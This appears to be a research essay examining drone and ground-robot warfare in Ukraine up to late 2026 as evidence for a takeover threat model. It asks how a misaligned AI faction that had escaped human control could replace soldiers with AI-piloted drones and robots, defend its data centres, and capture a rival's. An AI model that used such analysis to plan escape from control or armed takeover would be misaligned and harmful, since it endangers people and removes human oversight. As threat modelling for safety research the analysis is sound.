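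Ground robots provide clearer evidence of machines replacing soldiers. They completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, and President Zelensky equated each mission with a life saved. That must be an overstatement, since many soldiers would have survived the same trip, but people would otherwise have had to make those journeys. The robots still needed operators, so the number of missions measures how many dangerous trips they replaced, not how much labour they saved. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, wants to go further and has called for an "Army of Robots".

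How quickly an army replaces people with machines also depends on how many people it has. Severini argues that Ukraine's shortage of soldiers gives it good reason to use robots even where they perform worse than people. Russia can replace soldiers more easily and has less access to advanced electronics, so it has less reason to do the same. An AI faction with few human supporters would be more like Ukraine, and might accept rather poor machines to avoid depending on a human army that could change sides.

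Severini expects people to move from fighting to maintenance, training and improving the machines. A technician who keeps a hundred drones working could be worth far more to a faction than a rifleman, but the faction would need fewer technicians than riflemen. It might be able to hire away only the drone crews with a better contract, rather than bargain with a government for its whole army.

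## From human operators to software operators

A faction would not need to hire drone crews if software could do their work. Software already does some of this work in Ukraine. Engineers have automated some of the tasks in a drone flight much further than others.

| Task | Who does it at the front in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keeping the aircraft steady | Software on ordinary camera drones, usually the pilot on FPV drones |
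| Navigating without satellites | Software on long-range drones and some cargo drones |
| Flying the final approach | Software on many strike drones, after a person has picked the target |
| Finding targets | People and software together |
| Choosing which target to attack | People, with Russia's V2U drone as the probable exception |
| Coordinating several drones | Software in small groups, while larger swarms are still in tests |

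### From steady flight to choosing a target

Consumer camera drones such as the Chinese Mavic steady themselves in the air. FPV drones generally don't, so the pilot has to control their tilt, rotation and power continuously, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Kateryna Bondar wrote this 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, after dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with drone manufacturers.

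Long-range drones regularly navigate without satellites, because they have to cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border. An onboard computer compares what the drone's sensors pick up with stored satellite and terrain data. It is less clear whether software also flies the last stretch. Bondar found that pilots mostly flew it by hand on the Lyutyi, the drone that reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian refineries. In 24 Канал's *Бьют на 2000 километров*, the aviation expert Kostiantyn Kryvolap claims that all Ukrainian long-range drones now use AI and that a pilot probably doesn't fly the end of the route. He reasons that Starlink doesn't work in Russia and that a stable link would be extremely hard to maintain. He is inferring this rather than citing test results, though Ukraine may well have made progress since Bondar's interviews.

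Cargo drones have begun to navigate in groups. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes drones that take off one after another and fly to an area an operator marks on a map. Software plans the routes to avoid collisions, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry says the system helped the Da Vinci Wolves battalion double its deliveries within a month. But the ministry is promoting the system, and a single month's results could also reflect more drones or better weather.

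Many strike drones can now fly the final approach themselves, a function known as lock-on. KJZZ's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), an NPR report, describes a demonstration of the Lupynis, a drone from Yaroslav Azhnyuk's company The Fourth Law. A pilot flew it towards a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, selected the car on his screen and let go of the control stick, and the drone flew the rest of the way itself. Its software takes over for the last 500 metres, and dozens of Ukrainian units use it. The manufacturer ran the demonstration, so it shows that lock-on can work but not how often it works in combat.

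CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya, one of Russia's cheapest drones, has a basic form of lock-on. Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025.

Finding targets means picking out vehicles, guns or people in the video. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says its software analyses more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and helps to identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). That figure doesn't show how often the software mistakes a decoy or a tractor for a tank. Rob Lee told the BBC that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors (UNN, 2026, *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*).

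People still choose the targets in most cases, but there are disputed exceptions. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported that a Molniya drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, and that an analysis of the debris showed the drone had selected its own target. This conflicts with Bondar's account, in which a person selects the target and the Molniya's software follows a moving, high-contrast shape without recognising what it is. Russia may have upgraded the drone since then, or the debris may have shown only that the drone had the hardware needed to select a target.

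### Why jamming favours autonomy

A portable Russian jammer typically covers only 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target, so a drone that locks on from further away can finish its attack without the pilot. Lock-on also helps when a drone drops behind a hill or building and loses its signal. If jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found a target, lock-on does not help, and the drone also needs software that can navigate and find targets. Longer-range jamming therefore gives armies a reason to automate earlier parts of the flight.

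Fibre-optic cable eases the pressure to automate because the pilot can fly by hand all the way to the target. But the cable shortens the drone's flight time, and a 50-kilometre spool costs about $2,500. Bondar's 2025 study put the price of The Fourth Law's lock-on module at $50 to $100. The module controls only the end of the flight, so it can't fully replace the cable, but a higher cable price still gives an army more reason to automate.

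### How much lock-on improves the hit rate

The main evidence that lock-on works comes from Bondar's 2025 interviews. They suggest that it raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so that a target takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on the figures. But some of those companies sell the software, and interviews are weaker evidence than an independent trial of drones with and without lock-on against similar targets.

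The improvement also depends on how skilled the pilot already was. Highly skilled pilots have a success rate of 30 to 50 per cent without lock-on, according to the same study. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, whose drones include some with automated functions, hit 43 targets per 100 strike sorties in October 2026. A rate of 70 to 80 per cent would be less than double that of a pilot who already hits 43 per cent of the time.

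The percentages may also leave out drones that never locked on to a target. Suppose an army launches 100 drones, and jamming, weather or faults bring down 40 before the pilot sees a target. If the other 60 lock on and 45 of them hit, the success rate is 75 per cent of the drones that locked on but 45 per cent of those launched. Bondar also notes that a hit means reaching a reasonable radius around the target, so a tank may survive a hit that misses its weakest parts.

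The October hit rate could reflect either AI guidance or pilot skill. Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, roughly 0.5 per cent of the total, and Bondar estimated that it wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). If the AI-guided half of a force's drones hit 75 per cent of the time and the rest 15 per cent, the average would be 45 per cent, close to the actual rate, but good pilots could produce the same average without lock-on.

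Lock-on may also reduce the need for expert pilots because it is quick to learn. Soldiers can learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day, according to Bondar, while flying an FPV drone by hand takes extensive practice. Schmidt (2025), the former Google chief executive, who invests in companies that supply drones to Ukraine, says in an essay he co-wrote that a unit's power now depends on how many skilled drone operators it has. If he is right that such operators are scarce, software that lets a novice hit the target would reduce what an experienced pilot could charge either faction.

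### A drone without a radio

Russia's V2U drone comes closest to operating without a person. It carries up to 3 kilograms of explosive and has a range of about 40 to 60 kilometres. Ukraine's military intelligence service says it can search for and select targets by itself. According to UNITED24 Media, a person could also fly early versions by hand over the mobile phone network, using a Ukrainian SIM card.

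The Russian V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile modems. Those it recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of external communication. Nobody can steer a drone that can't receive commands, so the lack of communications hardware is much better evidence of autonomy than a manufacturer's description. Bondar concluded from it in 2026 that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. This evidence doesn't show how often the V2U picks a worthwhile target.

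Bondar's 2026 study describes seven V2U drones that left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar treats this as evidence that the drones chose their targets as a group. But V2Us recovered a few weeks later still had modems, so it is hard to rule out that a person redirected them.

The evidence for cooperation between V2Us is thin too. Bondar suggests that they recognise each other by wing markings, but says this is unconfirmed. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) attributes the swarm claim to radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov and notes that military intelligence didn't address it. Bondar is cautious about autonomous drones in general, saying in Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* that technology for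 operating with little or no human intervention still falls short of its promise.

### Swarms and their crews

In a swarm, drones share information and divide the work among themselves, so nobody has to direct each one. The Ukrainian-American company Swarmer says it has used early versions of this technology in combat since April 2024. Its software had flown in more than 82,000 combat missions by October 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025). Yet Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's AI centre, said in May 2026 that swarms were "currently in the testing phase".

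Both statements could be true, because a count of missions could include many flights in which the drones did little together. In Malay Mail's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?* (2026), an AFP report, Swarmer's US chief executive, Alex Fink, describes two ways of using the system. Software can send several drones to an area, where human pilots take over to attack, or people can select the targets and leave the strikes to the drones. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* says that live-fire trials have demonstrated swarms to an extent, but that neither army has used them on a meaningful scale in Ukraine.

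The groups have also been small. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, missions typically used three drones, though some units had launched eight and tests had involved up to 25. The typical group of one reconnaissance drone and two bombers had a crew that included a planner, an operator and a navigator, or at least one person per drone. Any saving in labour would therefore have to come from larger groups, which may be harder to run. At one stage, the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network.

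An army can also save pilots without a true swarm. According to *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026), Lasar's Group, the National Guard unit that had been struggling to find skilled recruits, had one pilot controlling five bombers in August 2026. This requires a fifth as many pilots as giving each bomber its own, but somebody still has to prepare all five aircraft.

The number of drones per operator can be a misleading measure of progress. OBOZ.UA's *В США показали концепцию воздушного щита из 1000 дронов* describes a US company's display in which one person controlled 1,000 drones. They took off, flew in complex formations without colliding, and landed. The company presented them as a possible shield against air attack, but they can't yet intercept anything.

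Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* that Swarmer's stated goal is to replace all drone operators, but that no developer will predict when that might happen. Serhii Kupriienko, another of Swarmer's founders, told Defense One (2025) that ordinary soldiers might eventually give a swarm basic instructions and leave the rest to software. Azhnyuk calls swarms "totally overhyped" and says autonomy in single drones matters more. Both men are promoting technology they sell.

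Britain hopes that better data will help small teams control many drones at once. In August 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham and President Zelensky agreed to develop military AI together (Prime Minister's Office, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, 2026). The deal gives Britain access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian collection of battlefield images for training AI. In September the British Defence Ministry invited companies to propose ways of using the data and said up to 12 would get access (Kyiv Independent, *Up to 12 UK companies to gain access to Ukraine's battlefield data*). The collection has more than 5 million labelled frames, which companies can use but not download (Livingstone, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, 2026). The agreement suggests that images from a real war are scarce and valuable, but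 it isn't yet evidence that the resulting swarms will work.

### An AI system at the controls

Armies put software on board drones because human pilots need training and lose control when the enemy jams the link. An AI faction could also fly drones remotely, receiving the video and sending commands over the same radio link that a human pilot uses now. The drone could then be an ordinary FPV model with no AI on board.

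This would avoid a serious limit on today's autonomous drones, which is that their software has to run on small, cheap chips. Developers therefore train small models for narrow tasks. Azhnyuk told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that his drones' AI is very different from the kind that runs in data centres. A faction could instead use its most capable systems to interpret the video and decide what to do. The war provides little direct evidence of how well such a system would fly a drone, because the pilots have been people or small onboard programs.

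If an AI pilot flew well enough, the faction would need far fewer copies of it than an army needs human pilots. Ukraine's drone branch flew 255,605 missions in October 2026. If the average mission lasted an hour, which is only a guess, about 340 of its drones were in the air at once, on average. A few hundred copies of an AI pilot could have flown them, with more for busy periods. Human pilots have to travel to their positions, wait for a target and sleep, but a copy that finished one flight could take over another drone hundreds of kilometres away almost immediately.

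The same systems could take over much of the analysis. Oleksiy Teplukhin, founder of the Ukrainian company Griselda, told Bondar that its software cuts the human labour needed to transcribe and sort intercepted Russian conversations by about 99 per cent. That is his own estimate and covers only one part of intelligence work. But a faction of AI systems would presumably be good at reading messages, watching video and comparing reports.

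Planning a long-range strike also involves a lot of this kind of work. One Lyutyi operator told Bondar that he usually received a plan of 15 to 20 pages, written by people he didn't know, with minute-by-minute instructions and information about air defences. An AI faction could use software as both planner and pilot, and pass the plan directly from one to the other. It would still need satellite images, radar data and other information from the real world, some of which might come only from human allies.

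### What the radio link cannot remove

Jamming would affect an AI pilot just as it affects a human one. The faction could use fibre-optic cable, or combine a remote pilot with onboard software for the final approach. Either way, it would need working communications at the launch site. Russia's elite drone organisation, Rubicon, already attacks Ukrainian antennas and satellite terminals, and a rival faction could do the same.

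Delay would remain a problem. Bondar (2025) reports that drone operators face signal delays of two to three seconds, in which a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres. An AI pilot might react faster than a person once it received the picture, but the picture would still show where the truck had been. The distance to the data centre would add little delay, because a signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of cable in about five milliseconds. The faction would therefore still want lock-on against moving targets.

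Remote pilots would also need computing power, electricity and enough network capacity to carry hundreds of video streams. If they ran in only a few data centres, a single cut connection could leave many drones without a pilot at once, whereas human crews scattered along a front don't all fail together. A faction could put smaller computers near the front, but it would have to protect, power and repair them.

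An AI faction could do without human pilots and still need people to carry, arm and repair its drones. Russia now offers drone recruits better terms than it offers ordinary soldiers, but piloting would be one of the first skills an AI faction could supply for itself. People who arm and repair drones might keep their bargaining power for longer, even though their work takes less training.

### Mistakes and rules

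Decoys are a reason to doubt that software could replace human operators soon. Both armies use inflatable tanks and fake artillery, and Bondar found that automatic recognition works less well in combat than in controlled conditions. Fog, rain and snow make recognition worse. Developers have to keep retraining their models because each army changes its camouflage. Larger AI systems might use more of the surrounding scene to spot a fake, but a rival would look for ways to deceive them too.

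Copying a software pilot would also copy its weaknesses. A decoy that fooled one copy could fool hundreds, whereas human pilots differ in experience and judgement. Software pilots could also misidentify unfamiliar machines. Images of Russian tanks might be of limited use for recognising a rival faction's new ground robots, and the two factions' drones might look almost identical if they came from the same factories. People in the area could help by checking what a target was.

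Law and policy also keep people involved in decisions to strike. The United Nations has urged controls on lethal autonomous weapons, and the United States and its allies keep a person in the decision, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon when Bondar wrote in 2025, but its forces still had people decide whether to attack.

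These rules depend on enforcement. Soldiers can face trial, companies can lose contracts, and governments can lose the support of voters or allies. A misaligned faction that had escaped human control would face little of this pressure. It might accept limits to keep human allies who insisted on them, or because its rival accepted the same limits. But competition already weakens restraint between states. Azhnyuk argues that Ukraine would lose if Russia let AI make attack decisions and Ukraine refused to. According to Bondar, Russia has continued to develop and use the V2U despite civilian casualties.

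Some of the present caution is practical rather than legal, and would apply to an AI faction too. Fink told AFP that Swarmer could not yet trust the technology to decide what counts as a valid target. A faction with unreliable software would waste drones and might hit its own machines. In Ukraine, the person who approves a strike can catch some of these mistakes. A faction could give that job to a more capable AI system in a data centre, but only while the link to the drone was working.

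## Taking and holding ground without infantry

Even if software flew every drone perfectly, an attacker would still need something on the ground to occupy a trench after killing the soldiers in it. Infantry take ground by destroying a defended position or forcing the people inside to surrender, then staying to keep the enemy from coming back. In a town they also search the buildings, because a single missed cellar can shelter a drone crew. Ground robots have destroyed many positions and forced a few surrenders, but they have rarely held ground for long.

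### Destroying a position

A ground robot can carry a much larger explosive charge than a small aerial drone. In late February 2026, the Deccan Herald reported, Russian soldiers occupied a thick-walled school in Kupiansk and hung nets over the windows to keep FPV drones out. Ukraine's Khartia Corps sent in robots at night, during a snowstorm that hid them from Russian drones, while their operators sat in a city far from the front. One robot fired thermobaric rockets, which are especially deadly in closed spaces, and forced the Russians back from the windows. Two others then exploded in or near the building and set off the ammunition inside. The school collapsed on at least nine soldiers, according to the officer who planned the attack.

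The 3rd Assault Brigade has a dedicated unit for this work, called NC13. Tucha's interview *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (2026) quotes its commander, Mykola Zinkevych, as saying that destroying a dugout takes up to eight soldiers, and that NC13 sends two explosive robots instead. The unit says it has saved 6,000 lives, by which Zinkevych means that robots replaced 6,000 people on strike missions. Even as a count of people replaced, that looks too high, because NC13 reported only a little over 400 strikes. At eight soldiers each, those strikes would have taken about 3,200 people, or fewer if the same soldiers went on several missions.

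### A surrender to robots

In the summer of 2025 the brigade's infantry twice failed to take a Russian position in the Kharkiv region, and soldiers died in the attacks. The brigade then sent four remotely controlled robots, each with about 30 kilograms of explosives, according to an AFP report carried by TAG24, *Ukraine launches over 100 attacks on warfront using ground robots*. An aerial drone dropped a bomb to help clear their path. The first robot blew up the entrance to the bunker, and the defenders took cover inside. A second robot stopped at the entrance without exploding. The Russians wrote on a piece of cardboard that they wanted to surrender and held it up, and two of them walked to the Ukrainian lines. Zinkevych told LB.ua that Ukrainian infantry occupied the position 15 minutes later without firing a shot.

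In April 2026, President Zelensky hailed the capture of a Russian position by robots as a new achievement. The brigade that carried it out said that week that the operation took place in 2025, and called it the world's first robotic assault to take prisoners without infantry. It could be a first only because it took prisoners, since Khartia's all-robot attack near Lyptsi came about half a year before it. The Lowy Institute instead considers the first to be the surrender of three soldiers to a robot near Lyman in January 2026.

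Surrenders to robots are still uncommon. *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* (The Jerusalem Post, September 2026) reports that NC13's deputy commander told Reuters that at least two prisoners had surrendered to the unit's robots. In the 2025 case, the two failed infantry attacks may also have worn down the defenders, so the robots may not be the only reason they surrendered.

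Much of the effect of these attacks comes from frightening the defenders. During Operation Vivaldi, the 3rd Army Corps' 2026 offensive near Lyman, NC13 fitted some explosive robots with two disposable grenade launchers. The robot fired both at a Russian position, then drove in and exploded. Zinkevych said that Russian soldiers had repeatedly mistaken this for the start of an infantry assault and left. An AI faction's human allies in a trench would be as easy to frighten as the Russians were, but a robot guarding its data centre would not flee to save its life, so an attacker would have to destroy or disable it.

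### Staying there

The Deccan Herald reports that most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries run out or the enemy finds and destroys them. After uncrewed machines clear a trench, soldiers must follow to hold it, or at least to change the robots' batteries.

In one well-known exception, a robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days in 2025 with no soldiers beside it. According to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026), it needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours, which works out to about 22 services. A machine gun can stop people from crossing a field, but it can't repair a trench or find out who is hiding behind the next hedge. The position would also have been much easier to hold if Russian forces made little effort to take it.

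Holding a whole front this way would take a great many trips. The Lowy Institute reports that one Ukrainian officer said Russian drones and rough terrain stop robots from reaching their destination four times out of five in some conditions. Suppose an army wanted one robot on guard at every kilometre of Ukraine's 1,200-kilometre front and had to replace each one daily. It would have to send 6,000 robots a day if one in five arrived, or 1,500 if four in five did. In August 2026 Ukraine's ground robots carried out about 810 missions a day for all purposes. Longer-lasting batteries and robots that could drive back for servicing would help a great deal, but a faction would still need to get the robots through the kill zone.

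### Searching buildings

Robots have not replaced soldiers in searching buildings. They struggle with physical obstacles and are much worse than infantry at clearing trenches or buildings, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Searchers have to climb stairs, open locked doors, move rubble and decide whether the person in the cellar is a soldier or a resident. A fibre-optic drone can attack someone in a cellar, but it cannot get past a closed door.

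Ukrainian units have often destroyed the building instead. The attack on the Kupiansk school was one example. In another, shown in footage the 3rd Assault Brigade released in January 2026, a robot carried 12 anti-tank mines to a building where Russian troops were sheltering. An army can do this when it has no use for the building, but an AI faction that blew up a data centre would destroy the chips it wanted to run.

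### What the mission counts include

The number of ground-robot missions has grown quickly. The November 2025 figure comes from the Deccan Herald and the rest from UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. All of the figures originate with Ukraine's Defence Ministry.

| Month | Ground-robot missions |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,900 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 |
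| March 2026 | 9,072 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 |
| July 2026 | 19,940 |
| August 2026 | 25,143 |

From March to August, the total doubled about every three and a half months. Units log missions in the Delta software, so some of the increase may reflect better record-keeping.

The Deccan Herald is almost certainly mistaken in describing the missions in November and March as the work of robots armed with explosives, machine guns or rockets. UNITED24 Media says most missions in the series are supply runs and evacuations, and Ukrainian soldiers have carried out only dozens of robot assaults. The ministry also said in June that robots had performed more than 50,000 "logistics and evacuation missions" that year, according to The Jerusalem Post. The monthly totals from January to May add up to 49,630, so the ministry was evidently describing the same series.

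Assault and sabotage seem to have made up a small share of robot missions in Operation Vivaldi. Robots completed about 15,700 missions and delivered around 3,300 tons of cargo, or roughly 200 kilograms per mission, according to RealClearDefense's *Can Robots Bring Maneuver Warfare Back?* (2026). NC13 counted just over 176 assault and sabotage operations. For a full-scale assault, the unit sends five or six explosive robots along with others that carry mounted weapons, according to TAG24. Even if each of the 176 operations had used ten robots, and each robot counted as one mission, assault and sabotage would make up only about 11 per cent of the total.

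On most missions, robots carried supplies and wounded soldiers, which helped soldiers stay in their trenches. The Atlantic Council cites a BBC report from November 2025 that robots were delivering up to 90 per cent of supplies to Ukrainian positions around Pokrovsk. Robots used this way make infantry more useful, because soldiers can hold positions that trucks can no longer reach.

### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

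The largest robot assault reported so far seems to have failed. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) reconstructs it from Russian military channels, which published the footage in early November. A Ukrainian website dates the clash to 28 October. By the Russian account, 18 robots carried two disposable anti-tank launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives to detonate on arrival. Russian reconnaissance spotted them, and drone crews stopped them with FPV drones and air-dropped munitions. Pro-Russian sources say all 28 were lost.

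Most of this account comes from the side that claims to have won. Ukraine's command had not confirmed the attack by 6 November, and Defence24 regards the exact location and the involvement of Ukrainian infantry as open questions. But 24 Канал says that no infantry took part, and counts this as the main success because no Ukrainian soldier could die. It also names a different Russian division as the target. "The Russian drones won this time," the military journalist David Axe (2026) writes in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, but he expects the defeat to matter little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of robots.

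Sending more robots may not solve the problem. If each of the 28 robots had independently had a one-in-five chance of getting through, five or six would have arrived on average, and the chance of losing them all would have been about 0.2 per cent. If the Russians really did destroy all 28, the robots probably failed for a shared reason, such as a route that Russian drones were already watching. In that case, a second wave on the same route would do no better.

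The robots may have needed the same preparation that tanks do. A month earlier, crewed Ukrainian armoured vehicles had reached heavy Russian fortifications near Lyman without coming under drone attack. Zoria (2026) reports in *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight* that the Institute for the Study of War took this as a sign that Ukraine had gained an advantage over Russia's drones there. The corps had jammed Russian drones during that advance. The attack with 28 robots came two weeks after the corps announced the end of the operation, by which time Russian drone crews may have recovered.

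### Robots behind the lines

In September 2026 the 3rd Army Corps revealed that it had been using heavy bomber drones to drop explosive robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines. On the first mission, bombers set down two robots about 15 kilometres beyond the front, but Russian soldiers noticed them moving and destroyed both. NC13 sent two more the same day, which reached and destroyed a shelter where Russian troops rested and regrouped, Zinkevych told LB.ua. He put the tactic's success rate at about 80 per cent and said the unit had been using it for four or five months.

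A robot can wait for days beside a path where soldiers mostly watch the sky. In one such ambush, a robot put two Russian soldiers out of action and wounded four more, according to RBC-Ukraine. Zinkevych said these attacks had led Russian commanders to ban movement on some routes. This evidence comes from the unit that invented the tactic, but the effect is plausible because a few hidden robots can make soldiers suspect every path.

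Ukrainian forces have tried something similar by sea. A drone boat can't land troops, but RealClearDefense reports that in July 2026 one put a ground robot ashore on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot opened fire on Russian positions. Neither tactic gave the attackers control of the ground.

Sources disagree about how much jamming affects these machines. Zinkevych says it doesn't stop his air-dropped robots, and the Atlantic Council considers ground robots harder to jam than aerial drones. 24 Канал argues that hills and vegetation make radio control on the ground considerably harder. All three could be right, since a robot may be far from the nearest jammer and still lose its signal behind a hill. Crews use Starlink, backup radios and airborne relays to stay in contact. The robot's camera is also close to the ground, so the operator usually needs a reconnaissance drone to see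 what lies ahead. An AI operator would have the same view and could also get the robot stuck in a ditch.

The robots also need a lot of preparation. Zinkevych told LB.ua that none of them is ready for combat when it leaves the factory. NC13 has its own workshop, with engineers, mechanics, welders and IT specialists, and each recruit takes a 28-day course. He said it is galling to drive a robot 20 kilometres and discover a few metres from the target that the charge won't go off. Other units often give up on ground robots after a few failures, which he blames more on poor planning, reconnaissance and repair than on poor driving.

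### The case for infantry, tested

The Atlantic Council article, written around January 2026, argues that ground robots "are not a realistic alternative to boots on the ground". It cites Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, who acknowledged that robots were already taking people out of the front line and reducing casualties but said, in the article's paraphrase, that current technology "remains insufficient to replace humans at scale". Its main example is a small group of Russian soldiers who slip past Ukrainian positions into a town, where other soldiers have to find them and then hold the streets.

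Some later evidence counts against this view. Monthly robot missions more than tripled between January and August. Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, told Reuters that infantry now perform 10 per cent of the tasks they did before the threat from the air became constant. His corps wants to replace about a third of its front-line troops by the end of 2026, and he has suggested the reduction could eventually reach 80 per cent. His figures are plans and estimates, and they don't show how many soldiers robots have replaced.

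Operation Vivaldi is a better test because it retook ground instead of only killing the people on it. Drones and ground robots went in first to strike Russian defences and clear mines, which reduced the risk to the corps's soldiers, but infantry still moved in to take the ground. Crewed vehicles and aircraft also took part, and *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (Axe, 2026) calls it a classic combined-arms operation "with a robotic twist". In *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (2026), the retired Australian general Mick Ryan likewise treats ground robots as one part of a mixed force.

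The size of the gain depends on what counts as holding ground. The corps claims 277 square kilometres, while Axe puts the area liberated at about 88 square kilometres (34 square miles). Part of the difference may come from land that neither army firmly held. According to LB.ua, the corps reported that in the first stage it cleared Russian infiltrators from 75 square kilometres but retook only 10 from occupation.

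Almost a year after the Atlantic Council article, robots still have not taken over the job it gave as an example, stopping infiltrators. In the forests near Lyman, Russian soldiers still walk 5 to 15 kilometres into Ukrainian territory, in groups of five to seven or sometimes alone. Ihor Mykhailenko, whose 53rd Brigade defends the area, told The New Voice of Ukraine that his soldiers kill them with drones, small arms and other weapons. He also said that strikes deep behind the Russian lines work less well in forest than in open country.

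Taking and holding ground with the machines of 2026 therefore still requires infantry, but for fewer jobs than it used to. Robots now carry the supplies and often attack first, while people follow to search the area and stay there. Nothing in this record suggests that robots could never do those jobs too. Their trouble with stairs, doors and batteries is an engineering problem, and Ryan describes the robots now in Ukraine as only the first generation. A more immediate problem for an army hoping to sell its help is that a faction might already need far fewer infantry than the army has.

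### Holding ground and denying it

Governments fight for land partly because their citizens live on it. An AI faction has no citizens, so it might be content to make most land too dangerous for its rival to use. Machines already do much of this. A spokesman for Ukraine's 66th Brigade told 24 Канал in November 2026 that the river east of Lyman had effectively become one large kill zone, where Ukrainian forces find Russian groups on both banks and destroy most of them. Mykhailenko describes the nearby forest in much the same way, with neither army letting the other move normally.

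Denial has worked for Ukraine even after an offensive. On 26 November, a spokesman for the 3rd Assault Brigade said Russian forces had so far tried and failed to retake the ground they lost in Operation Vivaldi, according to UA.News. But Ukrainian soldiers still occupy positions behind the kill zone, so machines aren't holding the front alone.

An AI faction would also need to keep some sites running. A kill zone is dangerous for every side's repair vehicles, and power lines that cross it can't be hidden. To protect a data centre from drones with a range of 40 kilometres, a faction would have to stop its rival from launching them within that distance, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. That is 18 times the area the 3rd Army Corps claims to have retaken in its offensive. Longer-range drones would still get through unless the faction had air defences.

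In open country, cameras and patrol drones might find most launchers, so the faction would not need a soldier in every field. Towns and forests would be harder, because a rival could hide drones in a barn and launch them weeks later. The faction could demolish all the buildings within range or pay people to search them. It could also avoid much of the problem by building in a desert, where a few robots could watch everything that moved.

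Infantry might be most valuable for capturing a rival's data centre intact. The attackers would have to clear the building room by room without damaging the chips or cutting the cooling. Robots might be able to do this sooner than they can clear a ruined school, since a data centre has flat floors, wide doors and good lighting. Until then, a faction might pay a lot for a few hundred trained soldiers for one night, but have no use for the rest of their army.

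## Building a machine army and the time it takes

A faction that wanted to do without soldiers would need a very large number of machines and a steady supply of replacements. Russia and Ukraine already make millions of drones a year, but they rely on human workers to build them. How long soldiers keep their bargaining power therefore depends partly on how fast drone factories can grow and whether they can do so without those workers.

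### Capacity, plans, contracts and deliveries

Published figures on drone output can refer to capacity, plans, contracts or deliveries. Capacity is the most that factories could make with enough parts, workers and orders. A plan is the number a government hopes they will make. A contract commits a buyer to pay for drones that may not exist yet. Only delivered drones are available for soldiers to use.

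Russia's best-known figure is a claim about capacity. In June 2026 Denis Manturov, the first deputy prime minister, said that Russian companies could supply more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, according to the state news agency TASS. In 2023 they had needed a month to make that many. Manturov was describing the results of his own work, because he oversees the defence industry, as the newspaper Kommersant noted when it interviewed him. At that rate, the companies could supply about 5.5 million drones a year, or roughly six for every member of Ukraine's armed forces.

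Russia's plan for 2026 is higher, at 7.3 million FPV drones and 7.8 million warheads, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Ukrainian News' *Russia sharply increases drone production* (2026). If Russia made 15,000 drones a day until the end of June, it would have to make about 25,000 a day for the rest of the year to reach 7.3 million.

www1.ru's *Russia is capable of producing about 15 million drones annually* (2026) reports a claim by Vasily Shpak, a deputy industry minister, that is about twice as high again. Civilian drones can't explain the gap, because Russia made no more than about 60,000 of them in 2025. Shpak's own minister, Anton Alikhanov, said in July that defence plants were already working at full capacity in three or four shifts, Lenta.ru reported. If that included the drone plants, they should have been making far more than Russia planned. Shpak may have been counting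 assembly lines that lack parts or orders.

More than 160 Ukrainian companies can together make more than 8 million FPV drones a year, according to National Security and Defence Council figures in Digi24's *15.000 de drone pe zi*. The plan for 2026 is to make 8 to 9 million, according to Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament quoted in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). That would require running almost every production line at full speed all year. Ukraine made nearly 5 million drones in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace.

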